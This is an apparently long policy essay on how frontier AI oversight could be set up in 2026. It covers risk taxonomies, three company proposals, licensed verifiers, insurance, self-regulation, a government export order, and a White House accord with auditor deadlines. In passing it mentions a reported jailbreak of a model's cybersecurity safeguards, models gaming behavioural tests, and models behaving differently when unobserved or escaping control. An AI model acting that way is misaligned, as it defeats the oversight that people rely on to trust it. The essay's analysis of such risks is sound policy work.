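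However, the model gives only limited support to starting with a taxonomy. Hadfield and Weingast describe the classification as an institution, with procedures and someone who has authority to settle unclear cases, so a list that nobody has the authority to interpret doesn't qualify. They show that such an order can sustain itself once it exists, but not how it would begin. A regulator that can impose a large fine by itself also has less need to coordinate with others.

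People can also agree on what counts as a breach without defining a risk. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government how they had trained and tested each model and what they knew of its dangers, and businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties. A buyer can check whether a model is on the register without judging how dangerous AI is. Hadfield points out that even the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks disagree about how dangerous it is, so agreement could take a long time.

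### From "biological misuse" to an enforceable duty

Suppose several governments adopt a taxonomy with an entry for "biological misuse", defined as using AI to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. A developer reading the entry would know what to worry about but not what to do. The table lists the decisions needed to turn the entry into a duty, with an invented answer to each.

| Decision | A possible answer | Does the entry settle it? |
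|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | Someone makes or spreads a harmful biological agent | Yes, in outline |
| Who might do it, and on what scale? | A person without specialist training, causing mass casualties | No |
| What is the baseline? | The same person with textbooks and the internet but no AI | No |
| How much added ability is too much? | A rise of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who complete a harmless stand-in task | No |
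| Which test measures it? | A trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't | No |
| What must the developer do? | Withhold the model until better safeguards bring it under the limit | No |
| Who checks and enforces this? | A licensed tester reports to a regulator that can block release | No |

One outcome a government might set for this risk, in Hadfield's example, is that a model should not make it more likely that a non-state actor could develop a biological weapon than existing tools without AI already do. This settles the baseline but only part of the question of who might cause the harm, because non-state actors include both beginners and trained biologists, and a model that helps one may be useless to the other.

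The limit on added ability is harder to set. Suppose 10% of people complete the stand-in task without the model and 15% with it. The rise is 5 percentage points, which the limit in the table allows, but it is also a 50% increase, which many people would find alarming. Hadfield's wording, taken literally, allows no increase at all, so a model that taught biology well might fail that test.

Even with an agreed limit, a trial may not give a clear answer. Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and 5 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 24. The developer could truthfully say that the trial found no statistically significant effect, and a critic could reply that the model might have more than tripled the success rate. If the model made no difference, the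 tester would need about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 5 points with 95% confidence. Asking the model exam questions would be much cheaper, but it would measure the model's knowledge rather than how much the model helps a person do the task. Someone also has to decide whether an unclear result should stop a release.

Biden's 2023 executive order left most of these decisions open. Hadfield notes that it required developers to report on tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, but didn't specify the tests. She proposes that governments choose the outcome they want and license competing private companies to turn it into detailed tests. She objects to letting AI companies and industry-led bodies decide, with little government input, how much risk is acceptable, and calls this a "democratic deficit".

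The taxonomy entry settles only the first decision, and only roughly. It is still useful because without it, one party might set a limit for deliberate attacks while another designs a test for laboratory accidents.

### Objections to starting with a list

The example shows why critics complain that a list of risks doesn't specify who will enforce it. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation commonly define acceptable risk, and that government and outside inspectors check compliance, whereas AI still relied mainly on companies governing themselves. Defenders of taxonomies reply that nobody expects a list to be enough without enforcement, and that it can help courts, insurers and customers who already have some power. The reply is fair where such enforcers exist and someone can settle disputes about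 what the list means, but without them a better list will change little.

Another worry is that a company that must write about every risk on a long list may write little of value about the worst ones. Filtering the list could prevent this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta's criteria are similar. Such a filter keeps the list short, but it can leave out serious harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to measure.

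Choosing which risks to list is therefore a political act, since it decides whose harms count. One participant in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues warned against treating contested policy choices as technical necessities. Engineers writing a taxonomy could easily do this without meaning to. Supporters can answer that every form of oversight involves choosing which harms to address, and that a published list at least lets people see the choice and object to it.

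Supporters of this approach can also point out that governments can share a definition of a risk without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan report that American rules limit the risk of nuclear reactor failure to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. The two countries can still compare their reactors, as long as both limits refer to the same kind of accident. Governments could treat AI the same way, which makes a shared taxonomy more realistic than a shared standard.

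The most difficult objection concerns risks not on the list. A company could satisfy every entry and its model could still cause a harm that no one had thought of. The company might also describe its model in a way that avoids a category with heavy duties, a kind of gaming that Ziosi and colleagues (2026) discuss. International standards handle new risks by requiring a process for finding them, whereas many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a fixed set. A taxonomy could include a duty to look for new risks, or a final entry for "any other severe harm". But under that entry, a developer and a regulator could disagree over whether a new harm was severe enough to count, which is the kind of disagreement the list was supposed to end. Someone would need the authority to decide and to add the harm to the list.

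## The case for building the oversight body first

Those who would build the oversight body first argue that only a working institution can produce the standards others want to wait for. A good test for a dangerous ability requires knowledge of the newest models, which developers have little reason to share with people who cannot demand it. Writing the test also takes costly computing and staff who could earn more working for the developers. Because models change every few months, someone has to keep revising the test. A committee that meets once to agree on a standard can do little of this.

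The *T.J. Hooper* ruling fits this account. The court existed long before anyone thought of requiring tugs to carry radios, and when a case came up, it decided whether they should.

People who want to build the oversight body first accept that a verdict needs a standard, but they want the first agreement to be about procedure: who decides, how others can challenge the decision, and what happens to a developer that ignores it. Business partners do something similar when they name an arbitrator in a contract without knowing what they will quarrel about. They accept the arbitrator partly because neither can predict whom the arbitrator will favour. Developers and their critics, however, can often guess how a particular board would rule, so their argument about standards may become an argument about who sits on the board.

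Some existing institutions have begun writing standards without waiting for the whole field. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), the standards would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. These duties need the least prior agreement, however, and an exchange would find it much harder to decide how safe a model has to be.

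### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

In June and July 2026, while the US government was improvising restrictions on new models, the heads of three leading developers each published a plan for outside oversight. The plans differ considerably in what the new body could do when it opened, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called them "remarkably similar".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if one of these risks made it unacceptably dangerous.

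The detailed version of this proposal is more cautious than Axios's description of it as a power to block releases immediately, "from Day 1". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review.

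Anthropic offers legislators several options for the agency's power to block releases. The agency might prohibit further releases itself, or it might have to sue the developer and persuade a court. Another option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

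That last option would give the evaluator great influence. Anthropic does not specify how large a risk must be to count as "significant", so evaluators would have to decide case by case, as courts do with "reasonable care". An agency that thought an evaluator too lenient could object that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time and access, but it could not object merely because it disagreed with the evaluator's conclusion.

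In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes an AI oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would write its own tests, revise them perhaps every quarter, and decide which models count as "Frontier-class". At first it would consult developers about the tests, but later it would write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

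At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and for signs that they deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

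The plan doesn't specify who would judge whether the tests were effective and robust, or how. Developers could keep the scheme voluntary for years by disputing the quality of the tests. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but that there had to be a clear and precise route to a mandatory one.

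In *This is how we can make AI safe for everyone*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), proposes an international forum led by the United States. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would set safety standards and analyse what models can do. Countries would join by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return they would get reliable access to advanced AI systems. Altman points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work during the Cold War, as evidence that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology.

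Altman mentions misuse and unsafe racing between companies but lists no specific risks for the forum to start with. He calls safety standards a basic condition for deploying AI widely, which resembles the standards-first view, but he wants to create a new institution to write them. The forum's main leverage would be access to advanced AI, but developers and their governments control that access and would have to withhold it on the forum's behalf. Enforcement is "the open question", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) put it, because inspectors can't look over a model in a data centre as they would an aircraft.

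| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Risks named at the outset | Power on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style regulator | Legislators name the risks, developers write their own safety frameworks, and evaluators and an agency judge them | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Penalties for breaking testing and reporting duties; power to block releases if legislators choose that option |
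| Body modelled on FINRA | The body itself, at first in consultation with developers | Cyber and biological threats, deception, evasion of safeguards, "other high-risk domains" | None over developers that decline to take part |
| International forum | The forum's government representatives, technical experts and others | No specific list | None of its own; it would rely on others to withhold access |

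None of the three proposals requires an agreed standard first, and none states how much risk is acceptable. Those that give the body more power at the start also specify its risks more exactly. Three cases can't establish a rule, but there is a sensible reason for the pattern. Amodei limits the blocking power to four risks to prevent its arbitrary use. People may accept an advisory forum with a vague remit, but they will probably want to know what a regulator is for before it can keep a product off the market. Anyone who wants a powerful body from the start may therefore need some agreement about risks first, though a short list could be enough.

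In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) set out a separate plan for the United States. It proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, as the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the evaluator could not block a release. It adds that most of what the plan needs "has yet to be built", including definitions of thresholds and the organisations that would assess models. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that by September OpenAI had gone further and was asking for alignment evaluations that a developer must complete before deploying a model.

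### Standards boards and licensed verifiers

Two other designs start from the assumption that people will go on disagreeing about standards.

Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board that would write standards for AI audits and keep revising them. They worry that separate groups are now producing inconsistent standards that nobody follows, and that a standard fixed today will soon be out of date. Private auditors could examine developers using methods the board had approved, as accounting firms do, so the board would not have to inspect every developer itself. They also want audits to cover the whole development process, since checking only the finished model would miss decisions made months earlier.

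Suppose two groups of experts disagree about whether a test for cyberattack skills should give the model extra software tools. Without a board, each group might publish its own standard, and developers could choose the easier one. A board could adopt one version for a year, collect the results and then reconsider. The losing side would find the decision easier to accept because it would still have a way to change it. But a board cannot make an unwilling developer submit to an audit unless a law gives its standards force.

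Hadfield's plan for licensed private verifiers, known as regulatory markets, would let several standards compete. The state would choose an outcome, the verifiers would certify developers against it, and developers would have to pay for this oversight. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters think that private verifiers will understand the technology better than legislators do and that competition will keep their methods current, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

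Legislators have taken up the idea in stronger and weaker forms. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate gives a company some help in court if it is sued, but not complete protection.

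Competition can improve verifiers only if the state can tell which ones are good, which is hard when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose the developers certified by a careless verifier together have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while those certified by a careful one have a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier would have an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. A regulator looking only at outcomes would probably see two perfect records, and developers might well prefer the careless verifier because its tests were cheaper.

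Catastrophes are too rare for the regulator to judge verifiers by them alone. It could also count near misses, or plant a known flaw in a model and see which verifiers find it. These methods need standards too, so licensing moves part of the dispute over standards from developers to verifiers without ending it. A single board, by contrast, stops developers from shopping around for standards, but if it adopts a bad test, everyone has to use it.

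### Learning from process duties

A more gradual version of the institution-first view would have the body enforce only process duties at first, then write stricter standards based on what it learns.

In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when it makes sense to use management-based regulation, which requires firms to do their own planning. A regulator could instead prescribe methods, which works best when firms are so alike that one method suits them all. It could also set a result for firms to reach, provided it can measure that result at reasonable cost. If firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator may do better to make firms plan, because they know their own operations best. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, since developers use different models and safeguards, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a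 model will help to start an epidemic.

The same difficulty lets developers satisfy process duties on paper, but comparing many plans would help a regulator tell good ones from bad. Suppose six developers must each test whether their models help beginners with laboratory work, and must send their methods and results to one body. In the first year, all six use exam questions, and two also run trials with people. The body notices from the trials that two models with almost the same exam score gave very different amounts of practical help. It can require trials from everyone in the second year, and after a few more years it may have enough results to set a limit. A developer with only its own results would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

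Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a related argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential to policy but think that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. A government that waits for proof of danger without requiring anyone to look for it gives developers an incentive to avoid investigating.

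The comparison with tobacco only partly fits AI. A duty to disclose can reveal evidence that companies already have, as it might have done with tobacco. But nobody yet has much of the evidence needed to write AI standards, so developers or outside researchers would have to find it.

Amodei says Anthropic followed a similar sequence. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It feared that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the worst dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had run into this problem several times with its own voluntary framework, and he warns that under a rigid list, requirements that matter little could take 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. It now thinks the risks are clear enough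 for binding rules.

This history only weakly supports the theory. Amodei's main example of new evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed how seriously frontier models threaten cybersecurity. He doesn't credit the disclosure laws with that discovery. Anthropic could presumably have learned what its model could do even if no law had required it to publish anything.

Gradual rules seem easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign and voluntary approaches up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. A law that requires what companies already do can start a reporting system, but the regulator learns little from it beyond what the companies chose to study, so somebody still needs the power to ask for more.

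In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), the American policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. They want the oversight body to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result may soon be out of date. They also want it to say openly that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. A body that followed this advice would be less likely to give the false assurance that Goodman and Trehu call audit washing, though the public might still take "certified" to mean "safe".

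### Industry money and capture

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the argument over which existing regulator to copy has received too much attention. The choice of institutional form "was never the hard part", they say, and something like FINRA could be reasonable. They think it is harder to keep the body independent, handle findings that are national security secrets, and win trust at home and abroad. The body must also secure access and skilled staff, and measure risks that nobody yet knows how to measure well. They do not think these problems justify delay, but they want the body's funding and access settled at the start, even though its tests will keep changing.

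Their first problem, that whoever pays for an industry-funded body will shape its standards, is also the most common objection to such a body. The body might go easy on large developers because it depends on their money, which would make its standards too weak. Or it might write rules that large developers can afford and smaller competitors can't, which can make the standards needlessly burdensome.

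Critics were making both complaints by September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that the three companies were developing Hassabis's idea together. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) later gave the planned body's name. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller competitor, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he didn't object to guardrails, only to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but that doesn't make his concern unreasonable.

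FINRA's record gives the complaint about leniency some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites an SLCG Economic Consulting analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. These examples also don't establish that industry funding caused the leniency, because publicly funded agencies can be lenient too. A fair test would compare regulators with similar powers but different sources of funding.

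#### Separating the money

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. For example, the RAND Corporation could provide security expertise and work with a civil liberties group. To stop a company from quietly withdrawing after a bad result, a single agreement would commit it to several years of funding and model access, including access to unreleased models.

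This protects the part where industry influence would do the most lasting damage. It also costs less than publicly funding everything, since writing a test is usually cheaper than running it on many large models. But the companies would keep some influence through the equipment. If the shared software is good at exam questions and poor at long, multi-step tasks, evaluators will tend to measure what it measures well. Nguyen and colleagues leave open who would supply the neutral money. A government could, but developers might then worry about political pressure.

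Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from government funds or a common pool and, in high-stakes cases, assigning them to developers at random. Suppose five evaluators judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. With random assignment, the model has a 20% chance of passing, but if the developer can try all five and publish only the best verdict, the chance rises to 67%. Random assignment removes this advantage, which exists even if every evaluator is honest, but it doesn't fix a weak standard that all five share.

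#### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI objects that most current schemes for licensed verifiers let developers choose and pay them. A verifier may lose customers if it is strict, and it keeps its fee even if a lenient assessment turns out to be wrong. The institute would instead make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake.

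Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $1 billion if a developer's model causes a disaster. The insurer thinks the chance in any year is one in a thousand, so it expects to pay $1 million a year and charges $2 million. If the true chance is one in a hundred, it should expect to pay $10 million a year and is charging far too little. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the model carefully, demand better safeguards or charge more. A verifier with a fixed fee and no liability would lose nothing directly by misjudging the risk in the same way.

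Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. If one caused $50 billion in damage, the insurer would pay only the first $1 billion and would have little reason to care about the rest. Even at the true chance of one in a hundred a year, the insurer would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so a careless insurer could look successful throughout. A law could require much more cover, but insurers might refuse to sell it without accident records to help them set a price. Courts would also have to decide when a developer was liable, and a vague legal duty would make the risk harder to price.

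#### What happened to self-regulation in finance

The libertarian Cato Institute questions whether a body like FINRA can stay self-regulating for long. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges mostly govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in if needed. SEC chairman William Douglas described government as keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, change and review the exchanges' rules. The private bodies survived, but the federal government increasingly determined what they could do.

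American constitutional law also supports building the oversight body first. Congress generally can't give coercive power to a private group without government supervision. In a recent case, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would face similar legal challenges. The Cato Institute points out that closer government supervision would fix this problem but bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

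The proposal would therefore have Congress charter several specialised private bodies, each under a federal agency with expertise in the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biology body to the health department. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests. Private experts could revise tests quickly, but a federal agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block its model, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

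This would limit how much a captured body could do and make each body's subject narrow enough for experts to understand. But a network of bodies needs some agreement on categories of risk before it can divide the work, and the boundaries between risks are not always clear. A model that can carry out long research projects without help might be relevant to both biology and cybersecurity, while the loss of control over such a model does not clearly belong to either. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) addresses company influence more directly. It proposes accepting the companies' offer to help set standards, provided that governments and civil society also take part and the results are enforceable.

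Supporters of the three views disagree on several questions of fact, including whether a body can make useful decisions before it has agreed standards, whether developers will obey those decisions, and whether written standards change what companies do when the body behind them is weak. They also disagree about how long agreed standards take to write and how much harm could occur in the meantime. Those who want shared definitions first need to know whether experts, governments and developers disagree about the risks themselves or mostly about how much risk to accept. The history of older industries could show whether regulators usually inherited their standards or wrote them after they started work.

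## Can an oversight body act before standards are agreed? The United States in 2026

Americans tried three kinds of oversight in 2026 without first agreeing on safety standards. In June the federal government stopped Anthropic from offering its two strongest models, although the government had published no rule about when a model is too dangerous to offer. In September six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors and write their own standards. In the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine their work unusually closely but gave them no power to change it.

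### The order that shut down Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using that model and another, Mythos 5. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

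The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can issue one much faster than a regulation because they don't have to publish a draft or invite comments. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer the models, or make them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to people who were already in the country.

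Export controls usually govern the transfer of a technology. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives text, while the model stays on a server. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order stretched the law to cover mere use of a model, raising doubts about whether the government had that power.

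The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. A company with customers worldwide would probably struggle to check everyone's nationality overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

According to Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, Anthropic reported that the government was concerned someone might have found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written support for its position.

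In a statement quoted by the British broadcaster LBC, Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Whether that is true depends on the standard. If a model failed as soon as anyone found a way around its safeguards, almost any popular model would fail. With 100 skilled teams attacking independently, each with a 5% chance of succeeding in the first week, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. A standard based on how much more damage the bypass allows than attackers could do with the tools they already have would stop some models and let others through. The government may have had something like this second standard in mind, but it didn't publish a standard of either kind.

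For the next two and a half weeks, the company and the government had to work out, without established rules, what would be enough to lift the order. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding and that it was trying to restore access. The Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it ended the order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

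#### Accountability or only power

The last of Bovens's three stages, consequences, clearly worked. The government took two models off the market within a day, which no auditor or evaluator could have done. The first two stages are much harder to see. Anthropic presumably explained itself to officials during those weeks, but the public learned little about what the officials asked or how they reached their decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed the order. Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities".

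The claim that standards must be settled first has three versions, and the case affects each differently. It contradicts the political version, that developers must have agreed to a standard, because Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken. It gives more support to the version based on fairness, because Anthropic had no published test to apply to Fable 5 before launching it and said after the order that it still lacked a detailed explanation. The case is also consistent with the logical version, since officials must have had some idea of how secure the safeguards should be, although they didn't tell the public what it was.

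Learned Hand also applied a standard that nobody had announced, but he published his reasons. Any tug owner who read *The T.J. Hooper* could see why a cheap, reliable radio was worth carrying. An AI developer that followed the news in June learned that a bypass might bring an export order, but not how serious the bypass had to be or which fixes would satisfy the government. The order therefore did little to build the case-by-case standards that supporters of an early oversight body hope for.

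The government has good reasons to act quickly and keep some evidence secret. Criminals may be using a model to break into hospitals while officials discuss standards, and publishing the details of a bypass would help attackers. But these reasons don't justify keeping the standard itself secret. The government could say that it will stop a model if a bypass lets an unskilled person attack well-defended systems, without explaining how to perform the bypass.

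An agency can also act quickly and still be subject to outside review. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency, and the airline can appeal to a separate board, which must decide within 60 days. But Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that government agencies ordinarily face. A developer that thinks an is-informed letter is unjustified may therefore find it easier to negotiate with the department than to challenge the letter.

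#### The government's confidential framework

The order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. The administration supported the executive order with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it kept confidential. In a September letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework. They wanted the government to develop its review process in the open as well as publish the result.

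Tech Policy Press compared the framework with export controls on computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. A chip maker can look up the limit and see whether a product needs a licence. The proposed equivalent for AI models combines a public threshold of computation or capability with secret tests. The threshold would let developers know in advance whether they faced a government review, and keeping the tests secret would stop them from training their models to pass.

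However, a developer would learn from such a threshold only that it faced a review, not how to pass one. Fable 5 would probably have been above any sensible threshold, and Anthropic would still have had to guess how much a bypass mattered. To answer the fairness complaint, the government would also have to publish the kinds of harm it was looking for and roughly how much added risk it would accept.

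OpenAI also restricted its release of GPT-5.6 that summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. A developer might restrict a release because officials asked it to, because its own tests raised concerns, or because a competitor had just lost two products overnight. Only in the first case would an outside body be holding the company to account. To tell which reason applied, outsiders would need to know who asked for the restrictions and what evidence would be enough to lift them.

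The June order shows that a government can act before anyone agrees on standards, but it is much weaker evidence that the government acted well. If the bypass was serious and Anthropic fixed it by 30 June, the order may have prevented real harm. If it was minor and the two sides simply reached a deal, customers lost access for 18 days and gained very little. The text of the letter, an account of the bypass with the dangerous details removed, and the reasons for ending the order would do much to settle whether the government acted well.

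### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord consists of technical controls on models, monitoring by an internal team, independent audits, and oversight by each company's board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reported that the accord was voluntary but "morally binding", and that it left room for federal legislation later.

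*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise described it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more bluntly summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five deadlines below. The last column shows how each step could help hold a company to account.

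| Deadline | What each company has promised | Possible part in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Collects information, but inside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Brings in an outsider who can ask questions and judge the answers |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Tells outsiders what the company plans to do |
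| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Gives the auditor something to judge against |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company has complied | Lets directors judge the managers |

The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before their own standards are due. This order can work, because an auditor hired in December can spend January learning how the company operates and start judging it in February. The auditor might also point out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write a standard will find it awkward to report later that it was bad.

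#### What an auditor needs

Accountants already have rules for this situation. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, an accountant should not take on a job without suitable criteria. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. They don't have to be shared by a whole industry, so a company's own standards may be enough.

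Suppose a company's minimum standard requires it to "maintain appropriate controls" on its AI agents' access to the internet. Two competent auditors could examine the same system and disagree about what is appropriate. If the standard instead requires that no agent in training can open a connection outside the test network, and that staff test this every week, an auditor can try to open a connection and read the test records.

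An accountant without suitable criteria can still carry out "agreed-upon procedures", which means performing a list of checks and reporting the results without giving an opinion on whether they are good enough. For example, an auditor might report trying 200 times to get an agent onto the internet and succeeding three times. That report would be useful even if nobody had decided how many successes were too many, as would a plain report of the 500 refusals.

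Audit firms sell both kinds of work and stand to gain when governments call for professional audits, so their views on what is missing deserve some caution. But their demand for criteria is reasonable, because an auditor can't reach a verdict without a standard to judge against.

Auditors lack criteria and also reliable ways to test against them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't usually make claims about risk that are precise enough for an outsider to prove or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a behavioural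 test only because its training taught it to game that kind of test.

Cotra's objection applies much more strongly to some parts of an audit than to others. An auditor can check today whether a company monitors its agents, who can download a model and how quickly staff can shut a system down, but can't say with much confidence whether a new model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching. If a company's first audit report covers only those checks, it doesn't show how the model would behave unobserved.

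#### Six companies with six sets of standards

Since the accord calls for internal standards, the companies could set very different ones. One might require staff to be able to stop a misbehaving agent within a minute, while another might allow a day. If both met their own standard, both could receive a clean report, and a reader who saw only the results would think them equally careful. A company that narrowly missed its own demanding standard would look worse than either. This gives companies a reason to set lax standards unless they have to publish them alongside the results.

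The promises carry no legal penalty, and Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then wait a year for a report. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises, on the grounds that they deceived their customers, and it might try the same with safety promises. This would be difficult if a promise was vague or nobody outside the company knew it had been broken.

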